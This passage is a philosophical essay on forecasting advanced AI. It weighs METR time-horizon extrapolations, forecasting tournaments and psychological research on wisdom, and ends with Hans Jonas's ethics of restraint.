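Fisher and Severini divide the people who argue about such forecasts into "transformationalists", who expect advanced AI to alter society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't. Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists such as Vinge and Kurzweil think the transformation is inevitable. Bostrom is a weak transformationalist because he thinks it is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible. Modis is a weak skeptic because he is willing to model the distant future but prefers a different curve. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology that far ahead.

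Fisher and Severini argue that the camps disagree less about the technology than about history. A person's position depends on whether they think non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead they think it reasonable to forecast, and whether they expect innovations to keep outpacing the obstacles to further innovation. They argue that science cannot prove an answer to any of these questions.

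They also suspect that some forecasts depend on the old curves even though they look independent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom set aside Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts instead. But in one survey, about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the surveyors had organised, and many of these respondents may already have absorbed the singularity literature. If so, the surveys partly reproduced the extrapolation Bostrom was trying to avoid.

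Both camps can use the same finding about research productivity. Fisher and Severini cite work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that the productivity of research halves about every thirteen years. Skeptics can reasonably take this as a sign that the easy discoveries are gone. But a society can keep ideas coming at a steady rate if it doubles its research effort every thirteen years, and rich countries have roughly done this by training more researchers. A transformationalist will say that AI could supply far more researchers than any university, though whether it can is partly a technical question.

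I think Fisher and Severini are right about forecasts for the end of the century but go too far in treating the dispute as one that evidence can't help resolve. The camps often expect different things over a year or two, and we can check which happened. Fisher and Severini also raise a problem that should worry any forecaster. Unlike Russell's chicken, whose predictions could not affect what the farmer did, people who believe that advanced AI is inevitable have a reason to race to build it first, and the racing makes it more likely.

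### Projecting a trend for one year

The most widely used trend in current arguments about AI comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do many of them and estimates how long the others would take. It then fits a curve for each model,

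p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the time a person needs for the task and p is the model's chance of success. β measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. METR also gave three doubling times for the best models' horizons, each based on a trend with a different starting date. The projected horizon a year ahead is 320 × 2^(365/d) minutes, where d is the doubling time in days.

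| Trend measured from | Doubling time (days) | Doublings in a year | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 | 1.86 | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 2.79 | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 | 4.12 | 93 hours |

Nineteen hours is between two and three working days, and 93 hours is more than two working weeks. Everyone using the table would extrapolate from the same measurements with the same formula, so their answers would differ only because they chose different starting years. Extrapolating for a second year would widen the gap much further, with the slowest trend giving about 70 hours and the fastest about 1,600, which is more than nine months of full-time work.

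The starting figure is also uncertain. METR gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5, so the middle trend could give anything from about 20 to 84 hours. That range is nearly as wide as the one produced by the choice of window in the first year. Over longer periods, though, an error in the doubling time matters more because it compounds, while an error in the starting figure changes every forecast by the same proportion.

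In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. Taking the full 20 per cent off the starting point would reduce the three projections to about 15, 30 and 74 hours. The correction matters less than the choice of window, but some of METR's checks were more unsettling. When METR replaced the real results of Claude Opus 4.6, the next model, with perfect scores on tasks under fifteen minutes, the estimated horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, even though the hypothetical results were strictly better. Leaving out the few publicly available tasks lowered the estimate from about twelve hours to about seven.

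METR said the greatest uncertainty came from which tasks were in the suite. It had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and people had been timed on only five of the 31 longest. Later in the year, METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. So all three projections in the table lay beyond what the original suite could measure reliably. METR also declined to fit an S-curve because, as Modis had worried, slight changes in early data can give wildly different ceilings.

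Ajeya Cotra actually made a projection like this in January 2026. She guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. She had started from the long-run trend and raised the result a little in case the recent speed-up was real. By March, after METR had estimated about twelve hours for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026).

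In November 2026, METR updated its measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the middle projection came closest. I would not read much into this, because the task suite had changed, the figure is second-hand, and one result isn't enough to establish which window to use next time.

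### Choosing the window by the mechanism

It is better to check whether companies changed how they build AI in 2024 than to wait and see which trend line proves right. If they did, the recent trend deserves more weight. Companies did begin to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever succeeds. This works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the measures showing acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy, and cautioned that other abilities might not have sped up as much.

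The November results fit this explanation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two tests that required judgement. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. In the other, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A forecaster who knew only the rising curve might have expected judgement to improve along with coding, but knowing how the training worked would have given them reason to doubt it.

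The mechanism behind the trend may be changing again. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it stressed that this share was uncertain. Its conclusion goes further than Anthropic's own September finding. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful before the report came out, so outsiders largely have to take the conclusion on trust. If it is right, AI is now helping to produce the trend, and even an estimate based on the 2024 window could be too slow.

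A long horizon on METR's tasks also needn't mean a long horizon at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from inside two companies to estimate the horizon on real tasks at an 80 per cent success rate. He puts it at about sixteen minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Real tasks are messier, and an employee who knows the project can often do them much faster than the outsiders METR timed.

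Naam concludes that the charts mislead people about both present ability and future growth. He is more convincing about present ability than about future growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October.

Past progress in AI is hard to extrapolate partly because nobody has a natural unit for capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about "exponential" improvement need a scale on which each step means the same amount of "better", as degrees do for heat, and that AI has no such scale. Measuring tasks by how long they take a human is easy to understand, but going from one minute to two may be a much smaller or much larger step than going from one month to two. A METR researcher notes that changing a single assumption in one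 model, about how difficulty changes with each further doubling, can move the forecast for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050 (METR, 2026).

### How well forecasters have done

Forecasting tournaments show how well people predict when they have to commit to their answers in advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, to forecast questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate. Over several months they made forecasts, exchanged arguments in teams, and revised their answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports how accurate they were on the questions that had come due.

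Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. Across four benchmarks, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6 per cent to the results that occurred, and the superforecasters gave 9.7 per cent. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. This happened in July 2025. Superforecasters often do well by assuming that things will change more slowly than excited people expect, but on these questions that habit seems to have made their forecasts less accurate.

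*AI 2027* made the opposite mistake. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario by comparing how far each measure had moved with how far it had been predicted to move. Overall, progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5. However, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

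They assigned these grades themselves. Weighting every prediction equally, instead of every category, raises the mean to 75 per cent and the median to 84. Still, few forecasters publish predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, is another exception. It graded 69 of its own yearly forecasts and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

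Forecasters can even err in both directions within the same survey. Participants in a 2025 survey, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, overestimated the year-end score on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88 per cent when the best result was 81. According to the AI Futures Project, they also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Someone who learned from the Olympiad to expect faster progress everywhere would have made a poor forecast of the software score.

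Evidence from social science suggests that extrapolation is hard to improve on. *Insights into the Accuracy of Social Scientists' Forecasts of Societal Change* (Grossmann and the Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes a study that gave 86 teams of social scientists historical data on matters such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias in the United States. In the spring of 2020, as the pandemic was spreading, the teams forecast each month of the following year. Six months later they could revise their forecasts using new data, and new teams joined, bringing the total to 120.

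The researchers compared the forecasts with simple statistical methods: assuming the historical average, assuming the latest value would persist apart from random changes, or drawing a straight line through the data. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than these methods, or than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Scientists did better if they had expertise in the subject, worked in interdisciplinary teams, used simpler models, or relied on past data.

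Almost everyone called that year unprecedented, yet experts who thought about what was special about it did not, on average, predict better than a straight-line extrapolation. Attitudes and life satisfaction may be more stable in a crisis than people suppose, and the result would probably be different for air travel. But it is still a reason for caution about the step from premise (4) to premise (5), since the methods people turn to when they stop trusting the past can easily be worse than extrapolating from it.

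None of these studies measures anyone's ability to foresee a singularity. Tournament organisers need questions that will soon have a clear answer, so they tend to test forecasts made under conditions that have changed little since the questions were written. A good record on such questions may not carry over to forecasting a singularity. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 1 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median expert gave 6 per cent. The institute found that participants' accuracy on the questions that had come due did not track their views on these longer-term risks, so it could not use the short-term scores to judge which group to believe.

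It is also hard to test a probability for something that can happen only once. If a forecaster gives a 5 per cent chance to each of a thousand different events and about fifty occur, that is good evidence that her 5 per cent forecasts are well calibrated. But if she gives a 5 per cent chance to a singularity this century, neither outcome would show whether 5 per cent was the right figure.

People can test a forecast of superintelligence before its final outcome if it describes the steps leading there. For example, a forecaster may expect superintelligence because AI will first automate programming, then the rest of AI research. Others can check whether each step happens, whereas they can't learn anything from a forecast that gives only a date until that date arrives.

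## How far wisdom depends on experience

A poor forecaster can still be wise. Someone who can't predict next year's house prices may know that her friend shouldn't borrow from his brother to buy a house. So failures of forecasting do not by themselves make ordinary wisdom unreliable. The argument also needs premise (3), that ordinary wisdom works by extrapolation and so depends on a future that resembles the past.

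### Why wisdom seems to need a familiar world

In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that young people become good geometricians and mathematicians, yet nobody expects to find a young person with practical wisdom. He argues that this is because practical wisdom deals with particulars as well as universals, and people get to know particulars only through experience, which takes time. A clever fourteen-year-old can follow a proof about triangles as well as an adult can. She can also repeat that it is sometimes kinder to say nothing, but she may not recognise when that applies.

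Aristotle observes that someone who knows that white meat is healthy, but not which meats are white, will not make anybody healthy, and that a cook who knows only that chicken is healthy will probably do better. Deliberation can go wrong because a person does not know that heavy water is bad, or does not know that the water in front of him is heavy. A transformation seems likely to damage knowledge of particular cases first. People could still believe that they should avoid bad water after losing the ability to tell which water was bad.

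In the 1980s Paul Baltes and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin turned a similar idea into something psychologists could measure. Their Berlin model treats wisdom as expertise in the important and difficult matters of life. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) lists the model's five parts in a summary of psychological theories: knowing facts about human nature, knowing strategies for handling life's problems, taking account of the social context, allowing for differences in people's values, and managing uncertainty. People build up the first two kinds of knowledge over years of living and watching others. Managing uncertainty depends less obviously on experience, and its inclusion means that even this model makes some provision for not knowing.

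If wisdom is a kind of expertise, it should develop under the same conditions as other expertise. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, identified those conditions for intuitive judgements, which come to mind without conscious reasoning. Kahneman had spent his career showing how often intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied experts whose intuition was remarkably good. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

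Kahneman and Klein both accept Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation calls up something the expert has stored in memory, and that supplies the answer. The fire commanders Klein studied usually considered only one plan. They recognised the type of fire, imagined how the plan would unfold, and carried it out unless they saw a problem. The two argue that such skill develops only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and people get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that these conditions are connected, because experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

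Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions: regular patterns and a chance to learn them. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not say how. Experts on world politics fail the first condition when they look far ahead. Philip Tetlock found that their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible. Firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding failed the second condition. The usual physics still applied, but they had never had a chance to learn how such a building burns.

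People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience, in environments that Robin Hogarth calls "wicked". Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for picking out patients about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and he gave them the disease because he did not wash his hands in between.

A singularity would satisfy neither condition. In Vinge's account, machines would keep changing which actions lead to which results, faster than people could learn. People also could not practise, since a civilisation presumably goes through only one singularity. The years beforehand might even be wicked in Hogarth's sense. If people handed more and more decisions to machines and each handover went well, they would conclude that handovers were safe, and might keep believing this until they made one they could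 not reverse.

This is a good reason to distrust anyone's gut feeling about a singularity, however wise the person is. Kahneman and Klein add that a faulty intuition can seem just as compelling as a sound one, so confidence doesn't help tell them apart. But their conditions apply to intuition, and wise people also think slowly. They may take advice or sleep on a decision.

Kahneman and Klein also say that one mark of a real expert is noticing when a situation is anomalous. A good doctor sees that a patient's symptoms fit no category she knows, so she stops relying on recognition and starts a deliberate search. She needs her experience to see that the case is odd, since a first-year student might find every case equally odd. But she does not then treat the patient for a familiar illness. Premise (3) seems to leave out this part of wisdom.

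### Judgement where the rules run out

Aristotle thought that good judgement has to go beyond the cases people had in mind when they made their rules. In Book 5 of the *Ethics* he discusses equity, which corrects a law in a case the lawgiver did not foresee. He says that laws have to be general, but some matters are too varied for any general statement to be right every time. Better drafting would not fix this, because the fault lies in the subject matter. When a law gives the wrong result, the equitable person decides as the lawgiver would have if he had been there. Aristotle compares this with the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

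Thomas Aquinas later gave the example of a besieged city with a law that its gates must stay shut. One day the enemy is chasing some of the city's defenders back towards the walls. Opening the gates would break the law, but the lawgiver wanted them shut to protect the city, and losing its defenders would endanger it. The guard who opens the gates may never have seen such a case, but he reasons from the purpose of the rule. A cleverer chicken would likewise have reasoned from the farmer's purpose in feeding it.

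Equity is therefore a counterexample to premise (3) if extrapolation means repeating what worked in similar cases. It still depends on the past, because the guard has to know what the lawgiver was trying to achieve. That becomes difficult when a change affects the purposes themselves. The people who wrote the law of inheritance wanted to settle what happens to property when its owner dies. If a machine copied someone's mind before he died, and the copy then claimed his house, it isn't clear that their purpose would favour either the copy or the children.

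Aristotle also says that equity is "a sort of justice and not a different state of character". A person who knew the law but could not tell when to depart from it would therefore be less just, rather than fully just but missing a separate virtue. Anyone who proposes a distinct wisdom for unforeseen conditions has to explain why it differs from ordinary wisdom more than equity differs from justice.

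Modern psychology has moved in a similar direction. In 2020, researchers with rival theories published the common wisdom model, an attempt to state what their theories share. It describes wisdom as morally grounded thinking about social life combined with good metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking. The moral part includes balancing one's own interests with other people's, seeking the truth and aiming at the common good. The metacognitive part includes considering the context, taking several perspectives, weighing short-term and long-term effects, and knowing the limits of one's knowledge. Unlike the Berlin model, it does not list knowledge about life as a component of wisdom.

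Johnson and colleagues go further and define wisdom by the problems that call for it. "If we lived in a textbook, we would not need wisdom", they write, because every problem would have a correct answer and enough information to find it. They think people need wisdom for intractable problems, and they distinguish seven ways a problem can be intractable. It may lie far outside a person's experience. It may be radically uncertain, so that nobody can list the possible outcomes or give them probabilities that aren't arbitrary. The process behind it may keep changing, or the result may change what the person wants. It may also involve values that have no common scale, a chaotic system in which tiny differences grow, or a calculation too large to finish.

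A singularity could easily be intractable in all seven ways. So Johnson and colleagues say people need ordinary wisdom in situations similar to those where Chowdhury says it fails them.

They explain how wisdom copes in terms of two levels of strategy. The lower level deals with the problem itself, often through rules of thumb such as "put family relationships first" or through stories about how things might turn out. People learn these rules by trial and error or from one another, and some, such as deferring to one's elders, have been passed down for many generations. At the upper, metacognitive level, people manage the rules by checking whether they have the information a rule needs, choosing between conflicting rules, and watching the results so that a rule that has stopped working doesn't lead to disaster.

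One of their examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist with a patient whose symptoms puzzle her. "Trust your judgement" and "trust knowledgeable experts" are both sensible rules, but they conflict here because a much more junior colleague knows the patient's history better than she does. Daphne responds with steps that are not themselves knowledge of cardiology. She admits to herself that she does not understand the symptoms, asks for the colleague's opinion, considers whether anything unusual about this patient makes that opinion less relevant, and then decides to adopt it.

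If this account is right, a transformation could make many of the lower-level rules useless and still leave a wise person able to notice and replace them. Premise (5) requires a capacity that does better than ordinary wisdom when the old lessons fail, but on this view ordinary wisdom already includes that capacity. The distinct-kind test supports the same conclusion. A doctor who knew as much as Daphne but would not ask a junior colleague would be less wise than she is, in the ordinary sense.

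### The same problem one level up

The reply is attractive, but it depends partly on how it defines wisdom. Defining wisdom as whatever manages intractable problems does not show that anyone can manage the worst of them.

The examples are also easier than the situations the theory is meant to cover. Johnson and colleagues describe Daphne's situation as outside her experience, but her humility helps because a colleague has the experience she lacks and knows the answer. Their other two characters rely on experience even more directly. Willa draws on her own life when she tells her quarrelling children to compromise. Ron, a political consultant, uses what he knows about voters and earlier campaigns to imagine how his candidate might lose. In a singularity, Daphne could ask every colleague and find that none had seen anything like it.

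A more general difficulty is that the upper-level strategies need a justification too. The usual reason given for seeking other viewpoints when facing something new is that people who did so have tended to manage better, including in situations that were new to them. This argument also extrapolates from experience, though the experience is of handling new situations rather than treating patients. It assumes that the next case will resemble the earlier ones in the respect that matters.

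The strategy does have a mechanism behind it, and the mechanism shows how it could fail. Suppose that n people each estimate some quantity, and each is typically wrong by an amount σ. Let ρ measure how far their errors go together, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if everyone makes the same mistake. The typical error of their average is then

σ·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If one person's typical error is σ and ten people's errors are unrelated, their average is typically wrong by 0.32σ, so consulting the group removes about two-thirds of the error. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.8, the average is typically wrong by 0.91σ, and consulting the group helps very little.

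The formula is mathematics, so no transformation could falsify it, but the value of ρ depends on the people. In ordinary life, a farmer and a banker make different mistakes because they have learned from different things. After a deep enough change, what they learned might be out of date in the same way, which would make ρ high just when people most wanted advice. Asking around would still be sensible, since someone might know something useful, but it would probably help much less than past experience had led people to expect.

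Intellectual humility is more reliable in an unprecedented situation, because people really are ignorant then and are right to admit it. But humility isn't enough to decide what to do. A ruler who admits he knows nothing about the strangers on his coast still has to choose whether to meet them or keep away. If he keeps away because caution has usually served him well, he too is relying on the past.

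This objection seems to show that premise (3) is true after all, which a defender of transformative wisdom might welcome, but it also applies to whatever is supposed to replace ordinary wisdom. People would need some reason to think that the new capacity worked, and it is hard to see how they could get one without drawing on the past. Chowdhury's case for symbiosis, for instance, relies on a precedent, so if extrapolation disqualifies the old neighbour's advice about the farm, it also disqualifies Chowdhury's.

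The reason might come from logic instead. In 1967, I. J. Good, who also described the intelligence explosion, proved that a person who chooses by expected value can never expect to do worse by looking at evidence before deciding, if getting the evidence takes no time or resources. The proof doesn't appeal to any past success, so looking first is about as secure as a policy for novelty can be. Applying the policy is harder, because waiting for evidence during a very fast change may do great harm, and a person will interpret the evidence using beliefs formed in the old world.

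Or people might learn the new wisdom from the transformation itself, the only source that depends little on the past. Kahneman and Klein's conditions would apply here too. The new world would have to be regular enough to learn from, and feedback would have to arrive before mistakes became fatal. Ordinary learning would also work under those conditions, and without them people would have little basis for either the old wisdom or the new.

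So premise (3) can be read broadly or narrowly. On the broad reading, ordinary wisdom relies on the past in some way. This is true, but it is equally true of every rival, so it doesn't support premise (5). On the narrow reading, ordinary wisdom only repeats what worked in similar cases, which equity and metacognition show is false. The argument sounds convincing when a reader accepts the broad reading and then draws a conclusion that only the narrow one would justify.

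Wise people living through a transformation should probably rely less on strategies that depend on easily broken regularities and more on strategies that depend on lasting ones. Deferring to elders, for example, works while the world changes slowly enough for what they learned in youth to remain true. Checking whether one's advice is working is a more durable strategy, because it requires only that the effects show up in time to change course.

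It is uncertain how far they can safely shift it, partly because the record is short. Families have quarrelled about money countless times, but there have been few changes as deep as the industrial revolution. The record is also biased, since people destroyed by a great change left fewer accounts of how they reasoned, and some of them may have been humble, open-minded and attentive to the evidence.

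### What psychologists have measured

The Berlin researchers tested whether wisdom keeps growing with age, as it should if it is simply accumulated experience. They asked people to think aloud about a difficult problem in someone else's life, such as that of a fifteen-year-old girl who wants to get married straight away, and trained raters scored each transcript on the model's five parts. Scores rose during adolescence but were roughly level from about age 25 to 75. The rise supports Aristotle's view of teenagers, while the plateau suggests that another thirty years of experience do not by themselves add much wisdom.

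However, the problems were invented and concerned strangers. Aristotle's particulars include how one's own daughter reacts to being told no, and a short description of an imaginary girl leaves out nearly all such detail. An older person might handle her own family much more wisely than a younger person handles hers, yet score the same in the laboratory.

In *Reasoning about Social Conflicts Improves into Old Age* (2010), the psychologist Igor Grossmann and his colleagues gave 247 adults in Michigan stories about conflicts between groups and asked what would happen next. People over 60 were more likely than younger adults to consider several points of view, allow for compromise and admit the limits of their knowledge. Two years later, the researchers compared Americans with people from the Tokyo area. Older Japanese participants did not score higher than younger ones, who already reasoned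 more wisely than Americans of the same age.

One plausible explanation is that a culture that emphasizes harmony more teaches young people what others learn gradually from their own conflicts. If so, people can get some of the benefits of experience second-hand. But both studies compared people of different ages at one time rather than following the same people through life, so generational differences could explain part of the result.

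Training studies offer more direct evidence on whether wisdom can improve without much new experience. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (2014), Grossmann and Ethan Kross ran three experiments with 693 participants, who reasoned more wisely about a friend's relationship trouble than about their own. The gap disappeared when the researchers told people to consider their own trouble as an outsider would. This worked as well for people in their sixties and seventies as for those in their twenties and thirties, and the older group was no wiser about its own problems. For *Training for Wisdom* (2021), Grossmann and others ran two experiments, with 555 participants in total, in which people kept a diary about their daily experiences. Those who wrote about themselves in the third person later reasoned more wisely about conflicts in their lives than those who wrote in the first person.

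These results fit the two-level account, because the participants improved by using what they already knew in a different way. They are weaker evidence about wise action. Johnson and colleagues explain that in tests of wise reasoning, people typically reflect on a dilemma and raters score their reflections on criteria fixed in advance. A person can get a high score for mentioning the other side's view and then ignore it. Training people to step back from themselves may also raise their scores partly because raters are looking for something close to that.

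Studies that score wisdom against fixed criteria can measure ordinary wisdom, but they were not designed to detect a distinct kind. If someone had a new kind of wisdom, suited to conditions nobody had met before, raters would still score her answers by how closely they resembled wisdom as psychologists already understand it. They might give her low marks, or high marks for the wrong reasons if she happened to mention uncertainty and compromise.

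Only one study comes close to examining what wisdom an unprecedented event requires. For *World after Covid*, Grossmann (2021) and an advisory board nominated 153 scholars, mostly in the behavioural and social sciences, and Grossmann interviewed 57 of them between June and December 2020. They included 11 fellows of national academies and 20 presidents of major scientific societies, according to the University of Waterloo's *World after Covid*. Grossmann asked each scholar to predict the most significant good and bad changes after the pandemic, and to say what wisdom people would need to sustain the good ones and overcome the bad. Pairs of coders sorted the answers into themes and agreed more than 90 per cent of the time.

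Coders found 23 themes in the experts' advice for overcoming the bad changes, and most experts mentioned only one or two. The most common was willingness to change political and social structures, which 24 per cent recommended, followed by a long-term outlook, at 16 per cent. Ten of the 23 themes were metacognitive, such as critical thinking and acknowledging uncertainty. Grossmann thinks this supports the idea that metacognition is central to wisdom, because only about a fifth of the experts knew any research on wisdom, yet the rest named similar qualities.

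The support is weaker than it looks. The figure of ten out of 23 counts themes rather than answers, so it depends on how finely the coders divided them. Moral advice came up about as often as metacognitive advice. When interviewees asked what "wisdom" meant, Grossmann offered "attitudes, strategies, and behaviors that can help master the pandemic", a definition broad enough to include wearing a mask. He also co-wrote the common wisdom model and the paper by Johnson and colleagues, so those two and the interviews are not independent evidence for the same view.

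The experts were less sure about the changes their advice was meant to address. In *Expert Predictions of Societal Change*, Grossmann, Twardus and colleagues (2021) report that the experts' predictions overlapped little apart from a few social themes, and that about half of the experts saw both good and bad sides to the same change. The predictions also followed the news, although the question was about the years after the pandemic. Expectations of political reform were more common after the protests that followed George Floyd's death, and political conflict became more prominent around the American election in November. Only about a quarter of the experts supported a given prediction with base rates, meaning how often such things had happened before.

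Their advice on sustaining the good changes was steadier. Metacognitive recommendations were the most common kind in nearly every period from June to December, and in September they tied with advice about helping others. This may be because such strategies depend less on the details of a situation than predictions do, but the advice could equally have been too general for any news to affect it. We can't tell which from the interviews, because nobody checked whether people who followed the advice did better than people who didn't.

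In The Conversation's *Words of wisdom*, Grossmann summarised what the experts thought people needed during the pandemic. They most often recommended staying connected with others, but also advised keeping some control over daily life, thinking about long-term goals and being optimistic. One defended optimism by noting that people had overcome such pandemics several times. That was a reasonable inference, because pandemics end and there have been enough of them to learn from, but nobody could offer the same reassurance about a singularity.

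## New ethics or old virtues: Hans Jonas and Shannon Vallor

Hans Jonas argued in the 1970s that technology had given people far more power than foresight. Shannon Vallor (2016) starts from much the same worry in *Envisioning the Good Life in the 21st Century and Beyond*, the introduction to her book *Technology and the Virtues*. Jonas concluded that people needed a new ethics and, because they weren't wise enough to use their power well, a good deal of restraint. Vallor instead thinks they need to retrain old virtues for new conditions.

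### What Jonas thought had changed

According to Jonas, all earlier ethics assumed that the human condition was fixed, that people could easily work out from it what was good for them, and that their actions did not reach very far. He illustrates this with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at how man ploughs the earth and nets the creatures of the sea, but never exhausts either. A Greek fisherman could not empty the Aegean, so he had to think about whether he was cheating his partner, but not about whether he was taking too many fish.

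Ethics suited these conditions. "Love thy neighbour" concerns someone alive at the same time and close enough to meet. People didn't need science to know how to treat a neighbour, and Kant thought they needed little knowledge of the world. Aristotle asked for more experience and judgement, but only about the situation at hand. Nobody blamed a person whose well-meant act did harm a century later.

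Jonas argues that modern technology has overturned all three assumptions. Its effects spread across the planet and last for generations. They also accumulate, so people who act later face a different world from those who began. The first mill owners to burn coal made no noticeable difference to the climate, but their successors add to everything burned before them. Jonas thinks people never face the same situation twice, because each round of technology alters the conditions for the next, so he calls the lessons of experience powerless.

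This explains how premise (1) could be true even without a singularity. But people can still reason from physics, as they did before the first atomic test. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius used measurements of how gases absorb heat to calculate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by several degrees.

Jonas's examples of technology applied to people themselves are harder to answer in this way. Until now, nobody has had to decide how long a human life should be. If biologists learned to stop ageing, people would have to choose. A society in which nobody died would have to stop having children, so it would have no newcomers to see the world for the first time. Jonas raises similar questions about controlling behaviour with drugs or electrodes, and about redesigning human genes.

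These questions concern the aims of life as well as the means, so they cast doubt on what seemed the most secure part of ordinary wisdom, knowing what is good or important. Jonas says that no principle of earlier ethics is adequate to deal with them. Yet when he discusses mortality, he quotes the psalmist's prayer to God to "teach us to number our days" and recalls Plato's remark that philosophy begins in wonder. Without knowing any cell biology, both authors had thought about things that an endless life might take away.

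Jonas also proposes a new imperative, to act so that genuine human life remains possible in the future. Kant asked whether a person could consistently will that everyone act on her principle. Jonas objects that the idea of humanity ending involves no contradiction, so Kant's test can't rule out one generation living well in a way that makes it the last. Jonas addresses his imperative to governments more than to individuals, because the effects he fears come from what millions of people do together.

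Jonas exaggerates how new this duty is. In Cicero's *On Ends*, from 45 BC, Cato observes that people think it wicked for someone to say he doesn't care if the whole world burns after he dies, and concludes that we owe something to those who come later. Cicero's readers could not burn the world, so the thought made little difference to what they did. A wise Roman brought to the present would only have to learn what people can now do to the atmosphere. He would not need a new kind of wisdom to see why human survival matters.

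### Restraint as second best

Jonas argues that projects once found only in books about utopias, such as remaking human nature, have become things a laboratory might attempt. Choosing well among them would take "supreme wisdom", which he says people do not possess. He thinks modern people are especially badly placed because they deny that there is any objective value to be wise about. He therefore asks for a new humility, which comes from having more power than foresight rather than from having little power, as the old humility did. Ignorance of the ultimate consequences becomes a reason for restraint, which he calls "the second best to the possession of wisdom itself".

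Jonas therefore only partly supports Chowdhury. He agrees that experience stops being a reliable guide, but he rejects premise (5), since he doesn't expect people to attain the capacity they need. He proposes something closer to ordinary caution instead. A lorry driver slows down at a blind bend where a walker keeps going, because the driver could do much more harm. Nobody would say that the driver needs a different kind of wisdom from the walker's, and a driver who didn't slow down would be foolish in the ordinary sense.

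In 1972, Jonas admitted that he didn't know how to make people hold back. He thought fear could restrain them when the danger was close enough to hit those who caused it, but not when the danger was distant, and he thought distant dangers mattered most. Awe of something sacred would work better because it forbids some acts outright, regardless of forecasts. But he doubted that philosophers could bring back religious belief just because people needed it.

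### The heuristics of fear

By 1979, when he published *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas had found more use for fear. His "heuristics of fear" is a method for finding out what we value by imagining its loss. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, explains that it involves two duties. People must first imagine the long-term effects of their actions, using the best available science. They must then let themselves be moved by the fate of people they will never meet. This fear has to be learned, unlike the fear of violent death that Thomas Hobbes relied on, which comes without effort. That is how Jonas answers his own earlier objection that fear doesn't reach far enough.

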